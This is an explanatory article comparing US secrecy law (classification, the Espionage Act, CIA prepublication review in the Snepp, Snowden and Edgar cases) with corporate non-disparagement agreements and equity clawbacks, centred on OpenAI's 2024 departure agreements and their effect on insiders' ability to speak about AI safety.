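# Non-disparagement agreements and equity clawbacks as private substitutes for secrecy law

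## How states and companies keep insiders silent

Non-disparagement agreements and equity clawbacks are contract terms that companies use to keep employees, especially former ones, from speaking against them. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company or its people. In a clawback, a company takes back, cancels or freezes pay or equity that someone has already earned. Companies commonly use non-disparagement agreements to end disputes quietly, and clawbacks to recover bonuses that were based on false financial accounts. The combination drew wide attention in May 2024 because OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had told departing staff that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company.

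Governments have long classified information as secret and imprisoned people for revealing it. A private company cannot do that, but it can build a substitute from contracts, private tribunals and property law. How closely the substitute matches secrecy law depends on these components.

Insiders' silence is a pressing problem in artificial intelligence because a company's employees may be the only people who could reveal that it is secretly breaking a safety pledge or a limit on development. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and identified whistleblower protections as one of the main ways to reduce it.

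### Classification

Governments classify information by formally marking it as secret. People who disclose it without authorization can face criminal penalties and lose their clearance, the official permission to see such information. In the United States, presidents set most of the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), a legal survey written for Congress, traces this practice to a 1940 order by Franklin Roosevelt. For decades afterwards, when the White House changed parties, the new president usually issued a new order, which sometimes reversed the previous one.

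That habit has lapsed. Barack Obama signed the order still in force, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees it. Neither Donald Trump in his first term nor Joe Biden had replaced it by early 2023, and *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, which ISOO's director wrote in August 2026, still treats it as the source of the rules.

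Under the order, only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials specifically granted the authority may decide that something is secret in the first place. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or come from work done by or for it. It must also fall into one of eight categories, including military plans, intelligence sources and scientific matters relating to national security. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". An official in significant doubt should not classify the information. Classification normally ends after ten years, or up to 25 if the official so decides, with exceptions for information such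 as the identity of human sources.

Companies need a substitute for classification because it applies only to information that the government owns or controls. Unless a firm is working for the government, its test results, board minutes and internal disputes normally fall outside the classification system, so an executive cannot have them classified to keep staff quiet.

To get access to classified information, a person must be found eligible, have a "need to know" for official work, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Some of these agreements also require prepublication review, which means signers must submit their writing to the government before publishing it. The CIA enforced this requirement against its former officer Frank Snepp. The state therefore relies on contracts too, with criminal law as a backup.

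That criminal law is patchier than most people suppose. No single statute makes every disclosure of classified information a crime, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and the Espionage Act of 1917, the main weapon, does not mention classified information in its general provisions. It protects information "relating to the national defense", a phrase that the Supreme Court has read broadly. The main provisions carry these maximum terms:

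| Provision | Conduct | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1924 | A federal officer or employee knowingly removes classified material, meaning to keep it in an unauthorised place | 5 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 793 (Espionage Act) | Unlawfully collecting, keeping or passing on national defence information | 10 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 798 (Espionage Act) | Disclosing classified information about codes or communications intelligence | 10 years |
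| 18 U.S.C. 641 | Stealing government property or records, or converting them to one's own use | 10 years |
| 50 U.S.C. 3121 | Intentionally exposing a covert agent, by someone with authorised access to the agent's identity | 15 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 794 (Espionage Act) | Passing national defence information to a foreign government | Life, or death in certain circumstances |

Section 793 is usually the main legal threat to an insider who talks to a reporter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2017), prosecutors must prove that the person wilfully passed on information with reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. At least one federal judge has let prosecutors establish that reason to believe largely from the fact that the information was classified,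 where the accused had access to it through their job. A wish to inform the public has not protected people from prosecution.

Most leakers can expect less than the maximum sentence. A contractor who gave classified material to the news site The Intercept received 63 months under section 793. Chelsea Manning, a soldier who gave a much larger collection to WikiLeaks, received 35 years from a court-martial, and Obama commuted the sentence in 2017. Many leakers are not charged. The Congressional Research Service found that, up to 2017, the government had used these statutes almost exclusively against people dealing with foreign agents, though prosecutions over leaks to the press were rising. The service also found in its 2023 survey that little in practice stopped senior officials from passing secrets to reporters when it suited the government.

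Agencies can also punish employees without a trial by reprimanding, suspending or dismissing them, or by revoking their clearances. A revocation may end a person's government career, and the board that hears federal employees' appeals usually cannot review it. People convicted under the Espionage Act may forfeit their retirement pay, which resembles an equity clawback except that it requires a conviction.

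Someone who objects to a secret can do so through official channels. Under Executive Order 13526, clearance holders are "encouraged and expected" to challenge classification they believe improper. Agencies must protect them from retribution and provide an impartial review, and a challenger who loses can appeal to a panel drawn from several departments. This route is slow, and the panel, which also hears requests from the public, had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office traced over half of them to agencies that had missed their deadlines.

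Intelligence employees and contractors have a separate channel for reporting wrongdoing. They can take what the law calls an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible, according to the *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* reports that Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority over what counts as urgent, so the head of the accused agency has no say. ODNI's *Whistleblower Protection Laws* also describes a right to be free from retaliation for such reports. The channel extends only to Congress, and an employee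 who goes to a newspaper instead gets no protection from it.

### The company's instruments

The first thing a new employee signs is usually a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to reveal specified confidential information. The company defines "confidential" and isn't limited to a list of permitted categories. It doesn't have to describe any damage, and it can often leave out an end date. If a former employee breaks the promise, the company can sue for damages or ask for an injunction, a court order to stop. Because a company can rarely show how much an embarrassing interview cost it, some contracts provide for liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance that the speaker owes for each breach without proof of harm. American courts may refuse to enforce a sum that works as a punishment rather than a fair estimate of loss. An NDA also cannot lawfully block a protected disclosure, which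 is a report to a recipient named in law that an employer may not punish someone for making.

A non-disparagement agreement can cover true statements and opinions as well as secrets, so it can restrict much more speech than defamation law does. A defamation suit fails if the damaging statement was true, but a company suing under a non-disparagement agreement generally has to show only that the person made the promise and broke it.

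Companies often obtain a non-disparagement promise when an employee leaves, by including it in a general release. In this document, the employee gives up legal claims against the employer, such as claims for unpaid wages or discrimination. Contract law normally requires the employer to give something in return that the employee was not already owed, usually severance pay. An employer that offers nothing new and threatens to take what the employee already has is in a weaker legal position, but the employee may have to go to court to establish that.

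The threat of losing equity is large because young technology companies pay much of their compensation in shares, options or similar rights. Staff earn this equity in instalments, commonly over four years, and the part already earned is called vested equity. Employees of a listed company can ordinarily sell vested shares on the stock exchange, but a private company's shares have no such market. Securities law restricts their resale, and the company's own documents commonly require its consent to a transfer or give it the first right to buy. Holders therefore wait for the company to go public, be acquired, or arrange a tender offer, in which they can sell shares for cash.

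The company decides when a tender offer takes place and, within the law, who may take part. It can hurt a critic by excluding them from the sale, without cancelling any of their shares. The critic still owns the stake but cannot turn it into cash, and may not know when another chance to sell will come. OpenAI's departure agreements tied silence to equity of this kind.

Many employment contracts require disputes to go to arbitration, where a paid private decision-maker settles them instead of a court. Hearings are private and usually leave no public record. Some arbitration bodies offer an emergency procedure that can produce an order to stop speaking within days. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, courts enforce arbitrators' decisions and seldom overturn them for ordinary mistakes of law. They can overturn them only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding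 the powers given by the contract.

A company can bring a trade-secret claim against an insider who never signed an agreement. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Since the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an owner can sue in federal court for an injunction and damages, which the court may increase to as much as three times the loss if the taking was wilful and malicious. The owner can also sue outsiders who knew, or should have known, that someone had disclosed the secret improperly. Some trade-secret theft is also a federal crime, with up to ten years in prison for an individual. But prosecutors decide whether to charge, and they must prove an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically. That requirement fits an engineer who sells designs to a rival far better than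 one who warns the public.

### Facts and criticism

Non-disparagement agreements restrict criticism even when it reveals nothing secret, whereas classification restricts only the disclosure of facts. A former intelligence analyst can say publicly that the agency's leaders are incompetent and its policy foolish, as long as the analyst reveals no classified details and meets any duty of prepublication review. A former company researcher bound by a non-disparagement agreement may be forbidden to express the same opinion of the company's managers, even about widely reported events.

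Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person or organisation. A non-disparagement clause is meant to prevent that kind of embarrassment. The ban is weaker than it sounds, because the order gives private people no right they can enforce in court, and the officials who might be embarrassed often work in the agency that classifies. Still, an official who wrongly classifies information can be disciplined under the order, while a company lawyer who drafts an over-broad clause faces no comparable penalty from the contract itself.

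Secrecy law can reach people whom a contract cannot, because a contract binds only those who sign it. Section 793 and several neighbouring sections apply to anyone, including someone who never held a clearance or agreed to keep secrets.

### When an insider stays silent

A simple model puts prison terms and frozen shares on one scale. An insider stays silent when the expected loss from speaking exceeds the value that he or she puts on speaking:

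*p* × *S* + *L* + *H* > *V*

- *p* is the chance of a penalty, as the insider judges it. An unenforceable clause still deters someone who believes that it would hold.
- *S* is the size of the penalty: equity lost, damages owed, or years in prison, converted into whatever the insider would give up to avoid them.
- *L* is the expected legal cost, in time as well as fees. In American courts each side usually pays its own lawyers, so even a winner can lose a great deal.
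- *H* is the expected harm to the insider's career, such as a lost clearance or employers who stop calling. It can arrive without any legal action.
- *V* is the value of speaking to the insider: the good it might do, the relief of conscience, perhaps a reward. It shrinks if nobody seems likely to act on the information.

Under secrecy law, prison makes *S* very large, but *p* depends on investigators finding the source and prosecutors persuading a jury beyond reasonable doubt. A company that controls a critic's equity can freeze it first and leave the critic to sue, which raises *p* for anyone who speaks under their own name. Speaking anonymously lowers *p* in both systems, but it often lowers *V* too, because people give less weight to a source they cannot identify.

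Multiplying *p* by *S* also treats a small chance of ruin as equal to a small but certain loss, though few people see them as equal. Someone with almost all their savings in one private company's shares may keep quiet at a value of *p* too low to silence a richer colleague.

A departing employee may have to weigh the loss of equity twice. Refusing to sign a release can put the equity at risk before the employee has criticised anybody. After signing, the employee risks the equity with each critical statement, and the company can cite the signed promise not to disparage it.

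## The CIA's secrecy contract: Frank Snepp's book

Frank Snepp was a CIA analyst in Saigon and one of the last Americans to leave the city, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Snepp v. United States*. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a memoir about the CIA in South Vietnam and the fall of Saigon, without showing it to the agency first. The government sued him for breach of contract instead of charging him with a crime. It accepted for the purposes of the suit that he had revealed nothing classified, and still won the right to his earnings from the book.

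### What Snepp signed

Snepp signed the contract in 1968 as a condition of his job. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980), he promised never to disclose classified information without authorization. He also promised not to publish anything about the CIA or intelligence work, during his employment or afterwards, unless the agency approved it first. This duty of prepublication review covered unclassified material too, so that the agency, rather than the author, would judge whether a manuscript contained secrets. Snepp signed a similar agreement when he left in 1976, which the Court cited as a sign that he had accepted the terms freely.

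The trial court found that Snepp had misled CIA officials into believing he would submit the book. By the time the government sued, he had received about $60,000 in advances, and his publishing contract promised royalties. The government asked for an injunction requiring him to submit future writing, and for a constructive trust over his profits. Under a constructive trust, a court treats money gained by betraying a position of trust as belonging to the party betrayed, so Snepp would have to hand over whatever he earned from the book.

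The defence asked in writing whether the government contended that Snepp's book contained classified information, or anything about the CIA that the agency had not already made public. The government answered that for this lawsuit it did not. This concession made the case easier for the government to win, because it led the trial judge to stop the defence from exploring whether the CIA considered any of the book classified. The remaining question was whether Snepp had skipped the review, and he plainly had.

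The trial judge granted the injunction and the trust. The appeals court kept the injunction but struck down the trust. It reasoned that Snepp had a First Amendment right to publish unclassified information, so his duty of loyalty covered only secrets. The government could collect only nominal damages, a token sum, unless it persuaded a jury to award punitive damages.

### Why the Supreme Court preferred the earnings

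In February 1980 the Supreme Court restored the trust by six votes to three, in an unsigned opinion and without full briefing or argument. The majority held that Snepp had breached his duty to the CIA whether or not the book contained secrets, because an author working alone may not recognise what would expose a source. It relied on testimony from the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, that sources had stopped working with the agency because of Snepp's book and others like it. The majority dealt with free speech in a footnote, writing that the government may place reasonable restrictions on its employees' speech and has a compelling interest both in keeping secrets and in appearing able to keep them.

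The choice of remedy depended on what the government would have to prove. Ordinary damages compensate for a measurable loss, and nobody could put a figure on the harm to American intelligence. The majority wrote that nominal damages would be "certain to deter no one". Punitive damages depended on a jury and might bear no relation to the government's loss or to Snepp's gain. To win them, the government might also have to disclose some of the confidences it was trying to protect and let Snepp's lawyers question its officials. William Colby, a former CIA director, had described the same difficulty in criminal cases, where prosecutors may have to confirm a secret in open court, or add to it, to convict the person who leaked it.

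To obtain a constructive trust, the government had to show only that Snepp had signed the agreement and published without review. The majority called this remedy "swift and sure", and fair to the author because it took only what he had earned from the breach.

The trust spares the government from having to prove harm, much as liquidated damages spare a company. But the trust takes only the proceeds of speaking, so the author ends up roughly where he would have been if he had stayed silent, apart from legal costs and wasted work. A company that cancels equity, by contrast, takes pay the person earned before saying anything. The trust also does little to deter a former officer who talks to a reporter for free, since there are no earnings to take. The injunction partly addresses this problem, because a court can fine or jail someone who defies it.

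### The dissent

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, argued that the majority had invented the remedy of making Snepp forfeit his earnings. Congress had passed criminal laws against some disclosures but had never authorised this remedy. Snepp's agreements mentioned dismissal and criminal penalties, but neither mentioned forfeiting earnings.

Stevens also denied that the profits came from the breach. If Snepp had submitted the manuscript, the CIA could lawfully have removed only classified material. The government accepted that the book contained none, so the agency would have had to clear it unchanged, and the book would have earned the same money. On this view, the government was unjustly enriched, not Snepp. The majority replied that Snepp had put secrets at risk by deciding for himself what was safe to publish. That is a good reason to punish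 him, but it does not explain why the penalty should be everything the book earned.

The dissent compared the agreement to a covenant not to compete, in which an employee promises not to work for a rival. Courts enforce such a covenant only if it reasonably protects a legitimate interest of the employer, the public interest does not outweigh that interest, and the restriction is no longer or broader than necessary. Snepp's promise had no end date and almost no limit on subject, which would invalidate most private covenants. The majority exempted the government from this test, which private employers have to pass, on the ground that law meant to preserve competition has no bearing on a contract that the CIA's director makes under a statutory duty to protect sources.

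Turner's evidence was weaker than the majority suggested. He did not explain whether the other books had contained classified information, and the trial judge barred Snepp's lawyers from asking whether particular foreign sources had stopped cooperating because of *Decent Interval*. Stevens also thought it was a mistake to worry that a trial for punitive damages would expose secrets, since the government could win those damages by proving that Snepp had deceived it about submitting the book. The government had told the Court that the appeals court's remedy appeared sufficient, and had asked for the trust only if the justices chose to hear Snepp's appeal.

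Stevens's broadest objection was that prepublication review restrains criticism of the government before anyone can read it. An agency could misuse its review power to delay a hostile book or to persuade the author to soften passages that contained no secrets.

### Snowden's memoir

By the time Edward Snowden signed his first CIA secrecy agreement in 2005, the standard text dealt with one of Stevens's complaints by having signers assign to the government all royalties and other payments from anything they published in breach of the agreement. Snowden signed three such agreements with the CIA and three similar ones with the National Security Agency (NSA), whose surveillance programmes he exposed in 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia quoted the terms, which also cover fiction, in *United States v. Snowden* (2019).

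Snowden published his memoir, *Permanent Record*, in September 2019 without submitting it for review, and the government sued for the proceeds that month. In its complaint, *United States v. Snowden* (2019), the U.S. Department of Justice stated that it was not trying to stop the book, which stayed on sale during the case. It made no claim against the publishers and named them as parties only so that the court could grant the government complete relief.

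Snowden argued that the agencies would never have reviewed his work in good faith and that the government had singled him out for his views. The judge ruled in December 2019 that he had given up both arguments by not submitting anything for review. Snowden had also shown slides marked as classified at public talks, and he pointed out that anyone could already find them. That did not help him, because classified material legally enters the public domain only when the government officially discloses it. A former employee may therefore need permission to repeat information that is already widely available.

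The final judgment, in September 2020, exceeded $5.2 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Obtains Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction Against Edward Snowden* (2020), and the trust also covers future income from the book and from 56 speeches. CyberScoop's *Snowden agrees to forfeit $5 million from ‘Permanent Record’ and speeches* reported that more than $4 million of the total came from the book. Lawyers for both sides had agreed on the sum, though Snowden had earlier argued that he could not pay, according to The Washington Times (2020). He lives in Russia, where American police could not arrest him, but a Virginia court had authority over his American publisher.

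### Challenges to prepublication review

Authors have had little success challenging *Snepp*. In 2010 the CIA sued a former officer over *The Human Factor*, which he had published under the pen name Ishmael Jones after the agency's review board refused permission, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Sues Author in Prepublication Review Dispute* (2010). Jones's side said the agency had spent 18 months refusing to let him publish "anything but footnotes". The judge did not find the question difficult and ruled that *Snepp* controlled it, the Federation reported. The court later put Jones's earnings in a constructive trust.

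The procedure has also become harder on authors than the *Snepp* majority described. Answering the charge of censorship, the majority wrote that if an author and the CIA could not agree on cuts, the agency would have to ask a court to block publication. In 1990, in a later case involving Snepp, a federal appeals court held that an author who disagrees with the CIA must go to court before publishing the disputed material, so the author now bears the cost and delay of a lawsuit.

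The broadest challenge to the system was *Edgar v. Haines*, which five former government employees brought in 2019 with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute. Mark Fallon, a former naval investigator who had written against the Bush administration's torture policies, got his manuscript back with 113 redactions, according to the ACLU's *Edgar v. Haines*. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA officer, waited 11 months for a decision on his book, though the agency generally aims for 30 days. Richard Immerman, a historian who had worked for the intelligence director's office, appealed and was eventually able to publish about 80 percent of what the agencies had first cut. His case is the most telling because the CIA itself agreed that some cuts were unnecessary.

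The plaintiffs lost. In *Edgar v. Haines*, Judge Niemeyer (2021) wrote for a unanimous appeals court that the system discouraged lawful speech enough for them to sue. But he read *Snepp* as requiring only that the restrictions be reasonable, and held that they were. He reasoned that the agencies must see a wide range of writing to find the small part that needs cutting. He added that by signing voluntarily the plaintiffs had waived their right to challenge the duty to submit, and that this could largely have ended the case. Because they had challenged the rules as a whole rather than any particular redaction, a few slow reviews were not enough to invalidate them.

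The Supreme Court refused to hear *Edgar v. Haines* in May 2022, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Critics still consider *Snepp* a weak basis for such a large system of prepublication review. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Brewing storm over pre-pub review* argues that an opinion with one footnote on the First Amendment should not settle every later dispute.

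Since then, authors have fought over individual manuscripts. In July 2025 a veteran sued the Defense Department over heavy redactions to *Three Faces of War*, which he says is unclassified (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Macmasters v. Department of Defense*). A year later Fondacaro (2026), writing for the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, reported in *CIA Demands Navy Vet Delete Entire Manuscript* that the CIA had told Zachary Young, a Navy veteran, to delete a whole book about his defamation case against CNN. Later that month, in *CIA Issues Contradictory Letters Shooting Down CNN Defamation Tell-All Book*, he called the agency's letters to Young contradictory. If his account is right, the CIA's demand went far beyond the narrow cuts that persuaded the court in *Edgar*.

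### What stands behind the contract

The CIA's written rules require reviewers to look only for classified information in a former employee's work, and not to refuse permission merely because the material is embarrassing. Goodman and Fallon alleged that the redactions to their books were meant to spare the CIA embarrassment, but the court in *Edgar* did not decide whether they were right.

The government could take Snepp's earnings without accusing him of a crime or proving one beyond reasonable doubt. This made the contract useful in his case, because the government conceded that there was no secret to prosecute him over. Snowden faced both criminal charges and a separate civil suit, which rested solely on his failure to submit his work for review.

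Unlike a company, the government can also prosecute someone who reveals a secret, even if that person has given up the money. For officials, the threat can last for many years. In October 2026, Khoroushi (2026) reported in *Just the Docs* that prosecutors had charged James Comey, the former FBI director, under the Espionage Act over an alleged leak in 2016.

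## OpenAI's departure agreements: how vested equity was tied to silence

OpenAI controlled much of what its staff had earned, so it could penalize former employees for talking even though it could not send them to prison. In May 2024 two of its most senior researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in the same week. They had jointly led the team working on the risks of very capable AI. Outsiders wondered why so few former employees would discuss the company. The journalist Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, traced their silence to the exit agreement. Staff could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign it or later broke it. Five days later, the news site Vox published the exit papers and the rules of the company that held the equity.

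### What employees accepted on joining

Equity was often the larger part of an OpenAI employee's pay. Business Insider reported a base salary of $300,000 alongside a yearly grant of about $500,000 in profit participation units, which OpenAI used in place of ordinary shares. Staff held these units through two linked holding companies, Aestas LLC and Aestas Management Company LLC. A quarter of each grant vested on its first anniversary, and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three years.

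OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) contains the condition that later caused the trouble. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims" covering everything up to the departure date. If they did not sign, all their units, including vested ones, went to zero, and they had to repay anything the company had paid out on those units since they left. The estate of an employee who died also had to sign.

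A new recruit had little reason to dwell on the release requirement, because companies often ask for general releases and the text did not suggest that this one would include a promise about future speech. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which left the drafting to OpenAI. The text also listed a few rights that OpenAI could not make a departing employee give up, such as claims over anything the company did after the departure date, but the freedom to criticise OpenAI was not among them.

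### Sixty days, or seven

After an employee resigned, OpenAI (2024) sent a letter confirming the end date and repeating that the employee had 60 days to sign a release "in order to retain such Units". But the release was a separate document, and a provision among its last numbered paragraphs made it void unless the employee signed within seven days.

Most former employees signed their termination papers, which expired after a week in two cases that Vox reviewed. One former employee asked for an extra week to go through the documents and was told by email to sign within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

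The two deadlines were technically compatible. OpenAI's offer lapsed after seven days, but the employee still had more than seven weeks to deliver an acceptable release. A confident lawyer might have used that time to draft and submit a plain waiver of claims. OpenAI could then have rejected its form, leaving the employee in a dispute over most of his or her savings as the final deadline approached. Someone with a week to decide, and perhaps no lawyer yet, was unlikely to find this route.

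### What the release contained

The first part of the document was the waiver named in its title, in which the employee gave up all claims arising from past conduct, including claims for unpaid bonuses, discrimination, retaliation and whistleblowing. Signers could still take information to government agencies, but they gave up any money an agency might recover on their behalf. A later complaint to the securities regulator cited this kind of waiver.

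The employee also agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone in future, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Since the list already includes "defamatory", the words "disparaging" and "derogatory" add something only if they cover true statements and opinions. The promise protected OpenAI's officers, employees, investors and affiliates as well as the company. It had no end date, and OpenAI did not promise in return not to disparage the employee. The exceptions covered labour rights that employees cannot waive and statements required by law or court order.

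How much speech the non-disparagement clause ruled out is open to argument. A researcher who published a safety warning could argue that the aim was to inform people, even if the warning hurt OpenAI's reputation. One signer, who later worked at the AI testing organisation METR, commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. The signer recalled assuming that the clause could not cover reasonable or factual criticism, and thinking it absurd that OpenAI might sue somebody for saying something true. That assumption may have been right, but the clause contains no exception for true statements.

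The same comments include a dispute over the non-interference clause, under which the employee agreed not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with current or prospective employees, suppliers and investors, among others. The post interpreted this as forbidding almost anything that might damage the business. On that reading, a former researcher would breach the clause by advising a friend against taking a job at OpenAI. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed, replied that the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships. The post's authors were not sure he was wrong, but a cautious signer would still have had to plan for the broader reading because a mistake would have cost so much.

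Employees also promised to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children. If any of these people repeated the terms to anyone else, the employee was liable. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence was a violation. The wording covers the "terms" rather than the fact of signing, but an employee who mentioned being under a non-disparagement clause would be disclosing a term.

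Because of this secrecy, outsiders could not tell a former employee who had no complaints from one who had promised not to voice them. Even after OpenAI released one signer from the non-disparagement promise, the signer hesitated to announce the release, because doing so would reveal that the promise had existed. The signer first wrote to the company's human resources department for permission.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* argued that the secrecy was especially harmful where former staff had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise governments. It listed several people in such posts, including at the American and British AI safety institutes, and estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. The estimate came from a list of former staff, so it is closer to an upper limit than a count of signatures, and some of the people first named turned out never to have signed. Hilton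 objected that people in these jobs seldom criticise individual companies in public anyway, since they need to look impartial. But an evaluator who has secretly promised not to disparage one of the companies being evaluated has a conflict of interest, even if the promise never changes a judgement, and readers of the evaluation had no way to find out about it.

Disputes went to arbitration in San Francisco before JAMS, a private arbitration company. The arbitrator could issue injunctions, and either side could still ask a court for an emergency order. OpenAI and the employee each had to pay half the cost of the proceedings, and the loser generally had to pay the winner's legal fees, which was a much greater risk for an individual than for a company then valued at about $80 billion.

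An employee who broke the secrecy or non-disparagement promises owed OpenAI "all damages" it might suffer, with no upper limit. The document also let OpenAI recover whatever it had given in exchange for the signature, expressly including equity.

### Paying people with what they had earned

In exchange, OpenAI promised only that the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". The release included no severance payment or additional units.

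Letting departing employees keep their vested equity is an odd thing to offer in return for a new promise, because vesting normally means that the employee has already earned it. It is like letting someone keep last year's salary if they agree to a new condition. Contract law normally expects the employer to offer something new. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

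OpenAI could have answered that by letting the employee keep the units, it was giving up a right to cancel them, which has value. The equity terms staff accepted on joining made the units conditional on a release, so the units were arguably not safe until the employee signed one.

This answer is weak because the joining terms referred only to a general release of claims. If that phrase has its ordinary meaning, OpenAI could insist only on a waiver, and it paid nothing for the lifelong promises of silence it added. If the phrase covered any document OpenAI found "acceptable", employees had in effect agreed years earlier to whatever terms the company chose to write. Courts are often reluctant to read contracts that way. The METR signer later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

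None of this was much comfort to someone who had a week to decide.

### Equity that stays in place and cannot be sold

One former employee declined to sign the first version and consulted a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then sent new papers in which it made a different threat. People who did not sign the exit documents would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or other company-arranged opportunities to sell their equity.

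OpenAI's holding-company agreement made this threat credible. Members could not transfer units without the company's consent, and the managing company, OpenAI GP LLC, set the timing and price of tender offers, how many units people could sell, and who could take part. The METR signer reported that OpenAI had not even allowed staff to donate their units or give them to a colleague.

Tender offers were also rare. TechBullion's *OpenAI Allows Investors To Sell Shares Annually*, a version of a CNBC report from June 2024, lists three in the company's history: in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024. An employee who missed the first had to wait nearly two years for the second. The exit papers also made participation depend on compliance with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", so even someone who had signed could worry about being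 excluded from the next sale.

OpenAI already treated former employees worse than current staff in these sales. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports that in at least two rounds, current employees could sell up to $10 million and former employees only $2 million, and that former employees usually sold months later. People who had gone to competitors could not join the official tender and had to sell through separate private deals. OpenAI said that the law required it to share sensitive financial information with every seller in the same tender, and that it did not want to give this information to rivals. That is a reasonable ground for separating out competitors' staff, but it does not explain why refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement should also exclude someone.

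Excluding a former employee from a share sale is harder to challenge legally than cancelling their equity, because OpenAI would be taking nothing away and the agreement already let it choose who could sell. The former employee might argue that the company had acted in bad faith, but would first have to show why it had excluded them. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, said in the CNBC report that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but would be far from alone, since private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over their equity.

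Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May and wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity. That could be true even if the company had left people's units alone but blocked their sale. OpenAI later told CNBC that "all eligible current and former employees" had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed on leaving. If so, the company had not carried out the threat to block sales either. But OpenAI decided who was eligible, so its statement does not establish that every former employee could sell.

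By August 2025, OpenAI was reportedly planning a sale of staff shares that would value the company at $500 billion, about six times its value when the exit papers became public (Fortune, 2025). A former employee shut out of share sales in 2024 might therefore have become much richer on paper but still been unable to pay for a house. A stock-market listing would have weakened OpenAI's hold over former employees. The company announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for one, but it was still arranging tender offers after that, according to Calcalist.

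### The 2023 documents and their signatures

The holding-company agreement, dated 10 April 2023, gave OpenAI several other powers over a leaver's equity. One clause let it reduce a member's vested equity to zero, but only if it removed the member on certain grounds, some of them technical, such as having too many people behind a single holding. Leaving the company is not a listed ground, so the clause would not obviously have applied to someone who resigned. Vox described the power more broadly, reporting that OpenAI could do this to any employee it dismissed, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company".

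One of the grounds is broad, however. OpenAI could remove a member, and then cancel the units, if it decided in good faith that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse to the interests of the Company". A company could plausibly reach that view of a prominent critic. The cancellation could date back to the conduct that prompted the removal, and the person would have to repay anything received on the units since then.

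OpenAI could also force former employees to sell their equity. The letter sent on resignation declared the employee a "Withdrawn Member", with no vote and no right to see the company's books. OpenAI could redeem a withdrawn member's units for cash at fair market value at any time, in its "sole and absolute discretion". This alarmed former staff because they had told the tax authorities that their units had a fair market value of $0 when granted, and some asked whether OpenAI could now take the units for nothing. Units worth $0 when granted could be worth more years later, when outside investors were paying high prices. OpenAI replied that it had never required a repurchase at $0, and it gave up the power soon afterwards.

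The various powers required different things of the company:

| OpenAI's power | What it needed | Effect on vested units |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel for failure to sign | No acceptable release within 60 days | Units go to zero |
| Recover after a breach | OpenAI "establishes" that a signer broke the release | Signer hands the units back |
| Remove and cancel | One of several listed grounds, including a good-faith finding of harm to the company | Units go to zero |
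| Force a redemption | The company's own decision | Leaver receives cash at fair market value |
| Exclude from a tender offer | The managing company's own decision | Leaver keeps the units but cannot sell them |

Altman signed OpenAI's agreement for both sides. He signed once as chief executive of the managing company and twice more for the members, the people who owned the units, because that company also had authority to sign for them.

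Altman had written in his apology that he did not know about the provision on cancelling equity. His signatures make him responsible for it but do not prove he knew, since chief executives sign long documents prepared by lawyers, and the release condition is deep inside this one. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge and received no direct answer.

It is harder to see how the executives who handled departures could have missed the threat. Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, and Jason Kwon, then general counsel, signed the resignation letter, which stated the threat in a single sentence. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. In a message to staff, Kwon wrote that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he accepted responsibility for how long it had gone on.

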